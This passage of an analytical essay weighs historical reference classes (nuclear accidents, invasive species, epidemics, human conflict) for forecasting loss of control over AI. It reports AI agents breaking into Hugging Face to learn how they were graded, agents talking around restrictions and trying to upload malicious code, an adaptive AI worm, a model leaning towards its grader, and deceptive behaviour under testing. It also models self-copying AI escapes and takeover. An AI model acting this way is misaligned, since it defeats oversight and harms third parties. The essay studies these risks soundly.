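where $u$ is the smallest loss counted, here $20 million, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly large losses become rare. Wheatley and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ at about 0.55. An accident ten times as costly is then only about 3.5 times as rare, so most of the expected loss comes from the few largest accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174.

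When $\alpha$ is below one, the average loss is infinite. Real losses must have an upper limit, but the average depends heavily on what that limit is. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, the expected loss is about $1.5 billion a year. If the limit is ten times higher, it is about $5.5 billion. A forecaster would have to choose between these figures by guessing the size of an accident that hasn't happened.

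The largest accidents may even be a separate kind of event. The four biggest radiation releases are all at least a hundred times larger than any other on record. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are outliers even for a heavy-tailed distribution, perhaps because past a certain point each failure sets off others. The evidence is thin, because the paper had only 15 releases large enough to use, and its test for dollar losses was weaker than the one for radiation.

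Engineers also estimate risk by listing the ways a plant could fail and calculating the probability of each. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds that such analysis greatly underestimates the losses from nuclear incidents. Defenders reply that most of these studies leave out certain causes, such as events outside the plant, and that critics read them too broadly. Either way, engineers who knew the machines well produced estimates that didn't match the record, so rare disasters are also hard to predict with the inside view.

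A falling average is weak evidence about the worst case because it mostly reflects common accidents. Suppose a technology has 100 small accidents a year that each cause one unit of harm, and some chance of a disaster that causes a million units. If the chance is one in 10,000 a year, the disaster adds as much to the expected harm as all the small accidents together. If it is one in 200, it adds 50 times as much. Fifty years without a disaster would be unsurprising in either case, with a probability of 99.5% in the first and 78% in the second. Engineers could halve the number of small accidents without learning which chance of disaster was the true one.

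### Nuclear weapons and luck

The worst accident with nuclear weapons would be a war started by mistake. People can't safely learn from a first example of that, so the evidence comes from near misses.

In January 1961 an American bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs aboard. One bomb went through most of the steps that lead to detonation. A government weapons engineer who reviewed the case in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and that the break-up could easily have shorted the switch. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it.

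It's hard to say how much of this was luck. The switch at Goldsboro was a safeguard that worked, and Petrov's superiors might have doubted the alarm too. Suppose there have been four near misses this serious. The chance of getting through all four was 92% if each had a 2% chance of ending in disaster, and 41% if each had a 20% chance. The record is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which is closer to the truth.

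Governments did learn from some of these scares. The United States put coded locks on many of its weapons in the 1960s and set up a hotline with the Soviet Union. But secrecy slowed the learning. The engineer's verdict on Goldsboro became public only in 2013, whereas an airline crash usually leads to a public report within a few years.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* is the fullest attempt to apply this history to AI. It separates three stages of progress that people often confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion spreads the products through society as people and organisations change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may keep rising indefinitely, but expect the effects on society to take decades.

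"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, factories gained little from electric power, because the benefits came only when owners rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be careful about adopting the next tool.

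Slow diffusion leaves time to correct mistakes before the stakes are high. The essay gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible. If it took this too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. On this view, companies will filter out dangerous systems through their ordinary buying decisions.

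Narayanan and Kapoor therefore treat control as a job for engineers and institutions, and people already know how to do much of it. A company can oversee an AI system without approving its every action. It can audit the system, watch for unusual behaviour, give it access only to what it needs and install a cut-off that stops it automatically. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part, regulators added cut-offs of this kind to stock markets.

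They object that comparing AI to a separate species confuses intelligence with power. Modern humans aren't much different biologically from their distant ancestors, but can change the planet's climate because of their knowledge and technology. AI adds to that technology. The right comparison is therefore between AI and people who have AI, and they expect AI alone to have a decisive advantage in relatively few areas. The way to prevent a loss of control is to keep capable systems from gaining power, whatever their goals are.

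They also expect markets and regulators to push companies toward safety. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was the most careful and has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They themselves give social media as a counterexample. Researchers still disagree about how much harm its recommendation algorithms have done, so neither customers nor regulators have put much pressure on the companies.

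The essay leaves out military AI, and says that the right nuclear comparison for AI accidents is nuclear power and not nuclear weapons. Reactor accidents hurt the country that has them, which gives governments a reason to be strict. This is reasonable as far as incentives go. But nuclear power is also the industry in which one accident did more damage than all the others combined, so the comparison gives less reassurance about the worst case. (Even Fukushima was nowhere near a global catastrophe.)

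### Does slow mean normal?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that institutions adopt technology slowly but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier tools. Slow adoption is much stronger evidence about the institutions than about the technology, and a new kind of change can still arrive gradually. The reply adds that any argument from past continuity, taken far enough, would rule out every large change in history.

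This seems logically right, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument only needs there to be enough time to notice mistakes and fix them, which doesn't require AI to be the same kind of thing as electricity. Their argument is in more trouble if early mistakes don't resemble later ones. They do with boilers, but may not with an AI system that recognises when it is being tested.

The essay calls this possibility deceptive alignment and describes it as an important engineering problem. Developers already test for deception, and they can look inside a system and use other AI systems to help. But a company that decides how much to trust a system by watching it do minor jobs is relying on behaviour that a deceptive system would fake. The paperclip robot is a poor guide here because it does not try to hide the theft.

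The critics also dispute the claim about people who have AI. Teams of humans and computers used to beat the best chess programs, but by about 2013 the human no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but treat chess as an exception. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The reply cites a projection that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and a study in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than people in debates. Neither result refutes the prediction yet, because the projection is only that AI will match people, and being persuaded in a debate doesn't require anyone to act against their own interests. The reply has a stronger case in mathematics, where AI systems have been solving problems that people had failed for years to solve.

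### Failures that look for gaps

The software that brought down the 737 MAX was dangerous, but a crew could stop it by cutting the power to the motor that moved the tail. Another crew did this when they met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before the first crash, and they landed safely. With the motor off, the software had no other way to push the nose down and did not search for one.

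AI agents sometimes look for ways around their restrictions. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki site to communicate with each other despite restrictions against it, and some attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

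In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a computer worm that runs on freely available AI models. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that it "adapts its strategy as it spreads from one device to the next." An ordinary worm exploits weaknesses its author knew about, so fixing them stops it, but a worm that can find new weaknesses might survive the fix.

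If a valve fails once in 1,000 uses and a second, independent valve does too, both fail together once in a million uses. Engineers rely heavily on this multiplication, but it doesn't work when something is searching for a case in which both fail. The risk then depends on how likely it is that such a case exists and that the searcher can find it, and a safety record made up of random failures is little help in estimating that, even if it covers many years.

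### The best answer from computer security

Proponents of the normal-technology view reply, with good reason, that some tools have always faced opponents who look for weaknesses. Human hackers, for example, have attacked computers for decades, and computers are still usable.

Kapoor and Narayanan developed this argument in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with the original essay's account of the economy but thought AI's risks abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. They concede that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to reform themselves. The danger of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

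Their precedent is the early internet. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and a 15-year-old could take down major shopping sites. For a while attackers had a large advantage. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their operating systems and getting better at sending out fixes. Governments didn't restrict computers. Programs that search for flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years, and although anyone can download them, they have become standard tools of defence. Defenders also have the advantage of full access to their own systems.

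Kapoor and Narayanan call their general approach resilience, which means making society able to absorb harm wherever it starts. They prefer this to restricting AI models, partly because they think freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They admit that governments have done little of the necessary work, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

This is probably the strongest form of the normal-technology case, but it depends on evidence from outside the class of tools. Hackers plan and adapt, so the history of computer security is partly a record of conflict between people. That record is encouraging about opponents who are few, work at human speed and can go to prison, but we can't tell from it what would happen with opponents that can copy themselves and work without rest.

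The incidents of summer 2026 fit either view. They did limited damage, and outsiders investigated the largest of them, as happens after a plane crash. But Matias and Zhang report that AI companies found similar incidents at other firms only when they searched for them after the first one became known. Aviation couldn't have improved as it did if airlines had failed to notice some of their crashes. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent incident reporting that covers freely available models and agents as well as those of the leading companies.

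They also give figures that seem to conflict with slow diffusion. By early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that downloading an agent is different from trusting it to run a power station, and their definition of diffusion makes that distinction. But an agent wouldn't need to be trusted by anyone to attack one from outside.

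The normal-technology view has also become more conditional. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the framework holds unless a discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that improves them. In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. This result supports the framework for now, but many people who fear a catastrophe are worried about the discontinuity that the framework sets aside.

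### What the tool record predicts for AI

A forecaster who had only the tool class would expect AI to cause many accidents of limited size. People would learn from most of them, and the risk per use would fall, but total harm could still rise for years as use grew. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis* reports an average of 0.55 nuclear incidents a year in the industry's early period and 3.6 a year between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, when countries were building reactors quickly. If the use of AI agents grew tenfold in a year while the risk per use halved, total harm would grow fivefold.

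The forecaster should also expect the worst accident to be much larger than the typical one, and perhaps larger than all earlier accidents combined. It may come after a long period of improving safety statistics, as the *Sultana* and Fukushima disasters did.

How well safety learning keeps up with a technology depends on how fast the technology changes. Airlines took about nine years to halve the risk of flying, and their aircraft changed slowly. At the recent pace, the length of tasks that AI models can finish would double 30 times in nine years. Developers can repair software far faster than airlines can replace aircraft, but the lessons from one model may not apply to the next, as the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggests.

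The safety record of tools provides almost no evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, because machines such as boilers never tried to keep running after their operators decided to shut them down. One therefore can't infer a small probability of losing control from the fact that thousands of machines have run over two centuries without escaping their owners or causing extinction. Many failed attempts to escape would be strong evidence of safety, but a record with no attempts is compatible with almost any risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are among the first real cases, and there are still too few to estimate a rate.

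## What do spreading organisms and more capable species predict?

Plants, animals and germs, unlike boilers, spread without anyone's help. The best evidence about things that copy themselves comes from biologists, who have recorded how often newly arrived species take hold, how long their damage takes to appear and how often people manage to remove them.

People also use biology to argue that more intelligent species displace less intelligent ones. This argument is separate from the one about spreading organisms, but the two are easy to confuse because rats on an island and humans in Australia were both newcomers that did harm. The rats are evidence about replication, which has little to do with intelligence. Humans are evidence about foresight and goals, but they are the only example of that kind of newcomer.

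### How often do newcomers take hold?

In a biological invasion, people carry a species somewhere new, it establishes itself by breeding there unaided, and then it spreads or does damage. In 1996 the ecologist Mark Williamson proposed the "tens rule", which holds that about 10% of introduced species establish themselves and about 10% of those become invasive, or about one in a hundred of all introduced species.

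*Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) tested the tens rule on all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. About half of the species that people took across the Atlantic established themselves, and about half of those spread, so about one in four succeeded at both stages. That is 25 times the rate the tens rule predicts. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) counted introductions worldwide and also found success rates far above the rule's for both mammals and birds.

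Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff have criticised the studies that fail to support the rule. Those studies probably do overestimate how often introduced species survive, because hardly anyone records a pair of escaped birds that dies in its first winter.

"Invasive" also has more than one meaning. Jeschke and Strayer counted species that spread, while other researchers count species that do harm. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), a report for the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, found more than 37,000 established alien species and evidence of harm from about 3,500 of them, including 6% of the plants and 22% of the invertebrates. But *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (NE CASC, 2024), from a climate research centre in the north-eastern United States, describes a study that puts the plant figure at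 roughly 20%, with 7.2% on some mainlands and 33% on tropical islands. The figures probably differ partly because Roy and colleagues count only documented harm, and they expect their totals to be too low.

A forecaster who chooses "introduced species" as the reference class can still get a base rate anywhere from 1% to 25%, depending on the type of species, the place and the definition of success. Even a single species can have very different effects in different places. The sea walnut, a kind of comb jelly, ate so much of the anchovies' food in the Black Sea that it helped cause the anchovy population to collapse. According to Roy and colleagues, it had no such effect in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea.

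### The quiet years

Some invasive species barely spread for decades and then spread quickly. In *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, Robeck, Essl and colleagues used dated specimens in plant collections to follow about 5,700 invasions in nine regions. They found a lag in 35% of the invasions, with an average of 40 years and a maximum of 320 years, for the sycamore in Britain. Lags were less common than biologists had assumed, and Robeck and colleagues attribute the earlier overestimate to poor statistical methods.

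They also have a plausible explanation for why lags end. In 98% of the lagging species that they could compare, the plants grew in a different climate before the expansion than after it. A plant may have been stuck somewhere that barely suited it until a few seeds reached a better place. (Uneven collecting could produce some of the same pattern.)

Where conditions are good from the start, introduced species start spreading much sooner. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* traced 23 pests that botanists had planted at an arboretum in Hawaii. The woody ones took 14 years on average to start spreading, and the herbs took five. None started between 23 and 89 years after planting. In such a place, 25 years without spreading is fairly good evidence that a plant is safe.

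The damage from an invasive species can come long after it spreads. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* warns that native plants may take several hundred years to die out after an invader arrives, so today's extinction counts leave out losses already under way.

A quiet record is therefore more reassuring if the newcomer has already had the chance to do harm. If an AI agent has behaved harmlessly on one company's computers, we can't tell from the number of quiet years whether it is like the Hawaiian plants or like a sycamore that hasn't yet reached the right soil.

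### Why early removal works and late removal rarely does

In 1905 five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague, and within three decades their descendants had spread across Europe. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* (2025) recounts how the biologist J. G. Skellam measured the area they occupied each year, took its square root and plotted that against time. The points fell on a straight line. This is what one would expect if the edge of the range advances at a constant speed $v$, because after $t$ years the area is

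$$A(t) = \pi v^2 t^2$$

People who wait twice as long before acting then have four times as much land to clear.

Muskrats also escaped in Scotland, where a campaign removed every one from an isolated population of fewer than 5,000. Campaigns failed in continental Europe, where muskrats were widespread. Bomford and O'Brien use these cases in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* to show how much eradication depends on keeping new animals from moving in.

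Other pests are also harder to eradicate when they cover a larger area. *Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle* cites an analysis of 53 infestations in which eradication succeeded about half the time when the pest covered 0.1 to 1 hectare, and about a quarter of the time when it covered 100 to 1,000 hectares. The size limit seems to be lower in national parks. *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes* (2026) suggests that plants there become unlikely targets for complete removal at one hectare or even less.

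*Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) covers 173 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, about half of which succeeded. Campaigns were more likely to succeed if they began within four years of detection. However, in the same team's earlier analysis of 136 campaigns, only the extent of the infestation had a significant effect. Delay probably lowers the chance of success mainly because the pest keeps spreading.

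In an eradication, the last animals are the hardest to remove. Bomford and O'Brien list three conditions that eradication requires. Hunters must remove animals faster than the animals breed at every population size, including the smallest. No new animals may arrive. Every animal that can breed must be at risk from at least one of the methods in use.

Eradicating a species can be hard even on a small island. Raoul Island, off New Zealand, covers under 3,000 hectares, but clearing it of goats took 12 years. The goats that survived each cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs. They also had less competition for food, so they ate better and their birth rate doubled. Hunters then had to remove twice the proportion each year to keep numbers falling. Finding the last goat took 1,000 days of hunting.

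Roy and colleagues report a much more encouraging figure, an 88% success rate across 1,550 eradications on 998 islands. People mostly attempt eradication where they expect it to work, so this rate doesn't apply to invaders in general. Roy and colleagues found no fully successful programme against established marine invaders. Bomford and O'Brien, reviewing the evidence up to the early 1990s, knew of no case in which anyone had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from a continent.

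### The arithmetic of copying

Removal keeps up with copying as long as the reproduction number $R$, the average number of new cases each case causes, stays below one. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, distinguish $R$ from $R_0$, its value in a population where everyone is susceptible. Both depend on how long a case stays contagious, how many contacts it has and how likely each contact is to pass on the infection, but $R$ also accounts for people who are already immune.

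In the simplest models, including the one in *Delay in booster schedule as a control parameter in vaccination dynamics*, the number is a ratio of two rates:

$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}$$

While few people are immune, the number of cases after $t$ days is $N(t) = N(0)\,e^{(\beta-\gamma)t}$, where $\beta$ is how many new cases each case causes per day and $\gamma$ is the rate at which cases end, through recovery or death.

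Suppose that 100 copies of a program are running on other people's computers without permission. Each copy makes 0.30 new copies a day, and defenders delete copies at a rate of 0.25 a day, so a copy lasts four days on average. Then $R$ is 1.2, and after 90 days there are about 9,000 copies. If defenders get slightly faster and raise the deletion rate to 0.35, a copy lasts just under three days on average. $R$ falls to about 0.86, and after 90 days roughly one copy is left. The number of copies would shrink just as fast if defenders left the deletion rate at 0.25 but made copying harder, cutting it from 0.30 to 0.20 a day, which would make $R$ 0.8.

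Delamater and colleagues stress that $R$ measures neither speed nor severity. If everything in the example happened 24 times faster, $R$ would still be 1.2, but the program would reach 9,000 copies in under four days. The early window lasts years for a weed but could last only a couple of days for software.

$R$ also depends on where something spreads. Textbooks often put $R_0$ for measles at 12 to 18, but a 2017 review found feasible values from 3.7 to 203.3, because how people live and mix varies from place to place. The share of people who must be immune to stop an outbreak is $1 - 1/R_0$, which ranges from 73% to 99.5% across those values. A laboratory test of an AI system therefore couldn't establish a single reproduction number for it, because the number would also depend on how many computers had the weakness it exploits and how hard their owners were looking for intrusions.

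The computer worm Conficker is an example of an artifact that spreads itself. In October 2008, Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw that Conficker would exploit. The worm appeared a month later and still infected millions of computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix. A coalition of companies and researchers then registered the web addresses that the worm was due to contact for instructions, which cut most copies off from its makers. Six years later, the makers had abandoned it, but it remained on nearly a million machines whose owners hadn't noticed or didn't care.

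Conficker did not meet the condition that every breeding individual must be at risk, because some copies, like shy goats, were out of reach. But unlike the goats, the copies couldn't learn. The worm stopped changing once its makers stopped updating it, and the leftover copies did little harm. A worm that runs on an AI model, like the one researchers in Toronto demonstrated in June 2026, might be able to learn.

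### Killing without meaning to

The plague bacterium killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, and imported diseases caused much of the death in the conquest of the Americas. Pathogens show most clearly that something can cause a disaster on this scale without hostility, planning or intelligence. Anyone who argues that AI won't be dangerous because it won't hate people has to explain why this record doesn't matter.

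Many pathogens also need their host to survive for a while, which limits the harm they can do. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to kill rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains had largely taken over, because a rabbit that lives longer gives mosquitoes more time to carry the virus to other rabbits. Rabbits also evolved some resistance, and Australia still has many of them.

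This protection depends on the pathogen having no other host species. The chytrid fungus infects hundreds of species of frogs and other amphibians. Some tolerate it, so it can persist in a pond while it kills off the others. Biologists think it has wiped out dozens of species.

Today's AI systems depend on people for chips and electricity, so in one respect they look more like the myxoma virus, which depends on rabbits. But a system that needs some people to run a power station doesn't need all eight billion. Similarly, the survival of frogs that tolerated the fungus didn't protect the frogs that couldn't.

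### The second species argument

The second species argument concerns a newcomer that is cleverer than the residents, unlike plague and rats, which spread without being clever. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a page written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, sets it out in three steps. First, humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. Second, if another "species" appears whose abilities exceed ours, people will no longer decide how the future goes, and the future will lose most of its value. Third, AI will be that species.

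A well-known 2020 version of the argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo adds a condition. Ngo argues that AI systems will become better than people at the tasks by which people keep control of the world, and that if these systems don't want to obey us, humanity may end up as only the second most powerful species on Earth. Ngo's longer statement of the argument therefore requires AI systems to be autonomous agents with large-scale goals that conflict with ours. Ngo was least confident that they would have large-scale goals. Humans succeeded partly because they badly wanted to survive and prosper, and a very intelligent system might not want either.

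An extremely intelligent system with no goals of its own wouldn't displace anyone. The AI Impacts summary leaves this out, so Ngo's version is better.

The main evidence for the argument is that large animals disappeared after people arrived. People reached Australia around 50,000 years ago or earlier, and it lost nearly 90% of its genera (groups of closely related species) of mammals heavier than about 44 kilograms. South America lost more than 80% and North America more than 70%. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, lost only about a fifth.

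Researchers still argue over how much of this was due to climate, since the American losses came as the last ice age was ending. Climate probably contributed. But many of the same animals had lived through earlier warm periods, and some survived for thousands of years on islands that people hadn't reached, as mammoths did on Wrangel Island in the Arctic until about 4,000 years ago. New Zealand had no great change in climate when it lost its moa, a group of large flightless birds. All nine species were gone within roughly two centuries of Polynesian settlers arriving around 1300.

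Hunters could have driven large animals extinct without intending to or even noticing. Suppose a population of large animals can grow by 2% a year and hunters take 3%. The population shrinks by about 1% a year, which would be hard to see from one season to the next. At that rate, a million animals dwindle to fewer than 100 in a little over 900 years. Small animals that breed quickly can make up for much heavier hunting, which fits the fact that most of the losses were among large animals.

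### Is intelligence what matters?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the second species argument as an intuition, but he has pointed out that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, despite being cleverer. AI Impacts makes the same objection with elephants and moths. If intelligence generally brought dominance, there should be many examples among animals, but humans are really the only one.

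The megafauna record covers dozens of extinct genera on several continents, but only one successful newcomer, humans. It therefore gives forecasters a sample of one species for judging what highly intelligent newcomers do in general.

The usual explanation for human dominance is that humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees did not, becoming able to pass on knowledge and add to it over generations. AI Impacts lists this as a reason to doubt the argument from more capable species, because it would mean that culture and tools explain human dominance better than the abilities of individual brains do. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish intelligence from power.

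The role of culture in human dominance over other species seems to be evidence both for and against an AI catastrophe. AI systems learn from much of what people have written, so they don't need thousands of generations to build up a culture. But people have that culture too, so AI would face opponents who already have science, armies and the ability to switch it off, whereas mammoths had no defence against spears and fire.

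Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema, that superior intelligence is not the key factor when one species wipes out another. In the Late Devonian, over 350 million years ago, land plants diversified and changed the atmosphere. This probably helped cause a mass extinction that removed three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

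Invasion biology offers more recent examples. According to Roy and colleagues, the brown tree snake wiped out the Guam flycatcher, and black rats were the only cause of extinction for two species of rice rat in the Galápagos. There is no reason to think the snake was more intelligent than the flycatcher.

Richards and colleagues say that a species can drive another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and that AI does none of these. People supply everything AI runs on, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep them alive. The researchers therefore think mutual dependence is far more likely than competition. Before AI could do without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and each step would give people a chance to intervene.

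A published reply accepts this point for most of natural history but argues that the last 100,000 years are different. People had nothing against rhinos, but they wanted the horns and were so much cleverer than rhinos that they could take them. A very large difference in intelligence may therefore decide which species survives, even if a small one does not. The reply also accepts that AI depends on people for now, but predicts that rival countries will hand over more and more of their infrastructure to AI to keep up with each other.

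The case of the Devonian plants weakens the claim that intelligence explains extinctions, but it offers little reassurance about AI. If plants could destroy most species by changing the air, a newcomer doesn't need to be intelligent to be catastrophic, so showing that AI isn't superintelligent wouldn't show that it is safe.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that if the whole chain of production ran without people, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were superfluous. The two sides still dispute how soon that could happen and whether people would stop at one of the checkpoints. The history of biological invasions gives little reason for confidence that they would stop. People introduced many of the worst pests on purpose because they were useful, and by the time the damage was obvious, it was often too late to remove them.

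Being useful to a more capable species also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Cattle are among the most useful animals to people, and there are more than a billion of them, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in Poland in 1627. But people decide where cattle live, when they breed and when they die. If AI kept humanity on similar terms, it would have taken over without causing extinction, and the argument from mutual dependence doesn't rule out that outcome.

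### Wild selection or domestication?

Another way to use biology is to predict which traits AI development will favor. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that it will tend to produce selfish AIs. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more copies than others. AI systems meet these conditions, since developers build many different models, base new ones on old ones and drop those that don't sell.

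Hendrycks then asks which systems will be copied most. Companies and armies compete with each other, so they will favour AI that gets results with little supervision. Over time this could reward systems that take over human jobs, deceive people when deception is useful and resist replacement. This could happen even if no one wanted it, because a company that held back would lose business to its competitors.

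In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they say that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the wild, nothing guides selection, and the traits that spread are those that help their carriers leave descendants. In domestication, intelligent agents choose which individuals breed and can select for whatever they like, including docility. Boudry and Friederich think that AI is closer to domestication. Even a ruthless market might favour obedient AI, because customers want products that follow instructions.

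Domestication is a good description of how AI models reproduce today, since people decide which ones to train and copy. But breeders can end up selecting for traits they don't want. If a farmer keeps hens in shared cages and breeds from the birds that lay the most eggs, the next generation is more aggressive, because some of those hens lay well by bullying their cagemates. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir selected whole cages by their total output instead, and within a few generations far fewer hens died.

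OpenAI's o3 was found to lean more towards what its grader would reward as training went on, which looks like the same mistake. The training selected for high scores and produced a model that sought them. This supports part of what Hendrycks says, although it arose within one company's training run and not through market competition.

Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI systems could gravely endanger society if they went feral, copying themselves and competing without human supervision. Invasion biology gives a reason to take this seriously, because the goats on Raoul Island were domestic animals that had gone wild. Bomford and O'Brien give annual growth rates after culling of 75% for feral goats and 86% for feral pigs. Thousands of years of breeding for tameness did not stop these animals from overrunning places where no one controlled them.

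The two papers disagree more about who will control how AI is copied than about biology. As long as people control it, AI is more like livestock, and the main risk is that they select for the wrong traits. If they lose control, the figures for rats and muskrats become more relevant than those for dogs.

### From islands to AI

A forecaster using only the record of spreading organisms would expect many escapes of self-copying AI to die out. Just over half of the 1,466 bird introductions in one global dataset failed, according to *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*. The forecaster would also expect an escape that took hold to be easy to reverse early and very hard to reverse later.

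Some conditions for eradication look better for AI than for goats. Pluess and colleagues found that eradication campaigns did best in man-made habitats, particularly greenhouses. AI systems run entirely in man-made surroundings, such as data centres, whose owners can control entry and shut off the power.

The condition that no new individuals arrive looks much harder to meet. Bomford and O'Brien doubt that anyone could eradicate feral cats in a region where people keep cats as pets, and they mention hunters who are thought to have released goats so they could hunt them. If a company has published a model's weights, anyone who has saved them can restart the outbreak. No search can reach a copy on a disconnected disk. The one clear advantage is that a fix that works on one copy should work on all identical copies, but that advantage disappears if the copies can change themselves.

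A forecaster should expect most of the harm from AI to be a side effect. In Roy and colleagues' data, invaders harmed native species most often by changing the ecosystem (27% of cases) or competing with them (24%), while predation accounted for 18%. The equivalents for AI would be using electricity, computing power, land or money that people need, or damaging systems people rely on while pursuing something else. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 did so to find information about how OpenAI was grading them, not out of hostility to the company.

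This record less clearly predicts extinction. Invasive species have contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions, but about 90% of the extinctions in which they were a major cause happened on islands, where native populations were small and had nowhere to go. Humans are numerous, live on every continent and eat almost anything, so they are very unlike an island species such as the Guam flycatcher. Living across whole continents did not save the large animals of Australia and the Americas, but the newcomers there were humans, who could plan. How much extinction risk a forecaster infers from these cases therefore depends mostly on whether advanced AI would be more like an invasive animal such as the rat or more like humans, who can plan.

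## What do conflicts between human groups predict?

Human groups in conflict can offer each other truces, fake retreats and look for allies. In the spring of 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England, with dummy landing craft and false radio traffic, to persuade German commanders that the main landing would come near Calais. Germany kept an entire army waiting there for weeks after the real landing in Normandy. The records of boilers, weeds and viruses contain no strategies like these, and the giant marsupials of Australia could not use them when people first arrived.

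An opponent that plans can look for the weak point in a defence, but it also weighs what it would lose in a fight, and it can accept an offer instead. This is why most disputes between states end without a war.

### Why rivals usually make a deal

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, turned this observation into a model that many later studies start from.

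Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability $p$, and the war costs A an amount $c_A$ and B an amount $c_B$. On average A gets $p - c_A$ from fighting and B gets $1 - p - c_B$. Both sides therefore prefer a deal that gives A a share $x$ if

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

This range is $c_A + c_B$ wide, so if war costs anything, some deal is better for both. In Fearon's example, two people can agree on how to split $100, or they can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with even odds. Each would gain $30 on average by fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

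In this model, a weak party can lose everything in a peaceful bargain. If A has a 95% chance of winning and each side's losses from war would equal 0.1 of what is at stake, B would hand over everything rather than fight. A forecast of peace between people and AI would therefore not rule out a takeover.

The model assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the two can divide whatever they are fighting over. Fearon thinks states can nearly always find a way to divide it. They can pay for territory, as the United States did for Louisiana and Alaska, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts.

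One reason wars still happen is that the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and each would lose 0.1 of the value of what they are disputing by fighting. A will accept no less than 0.6 of that value and B will give up no more than 0.5, so they can't agree on a split. Asking each other about their strength won't resolve the disagreement, because both gain by exaggerating it.

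### When power is shifting

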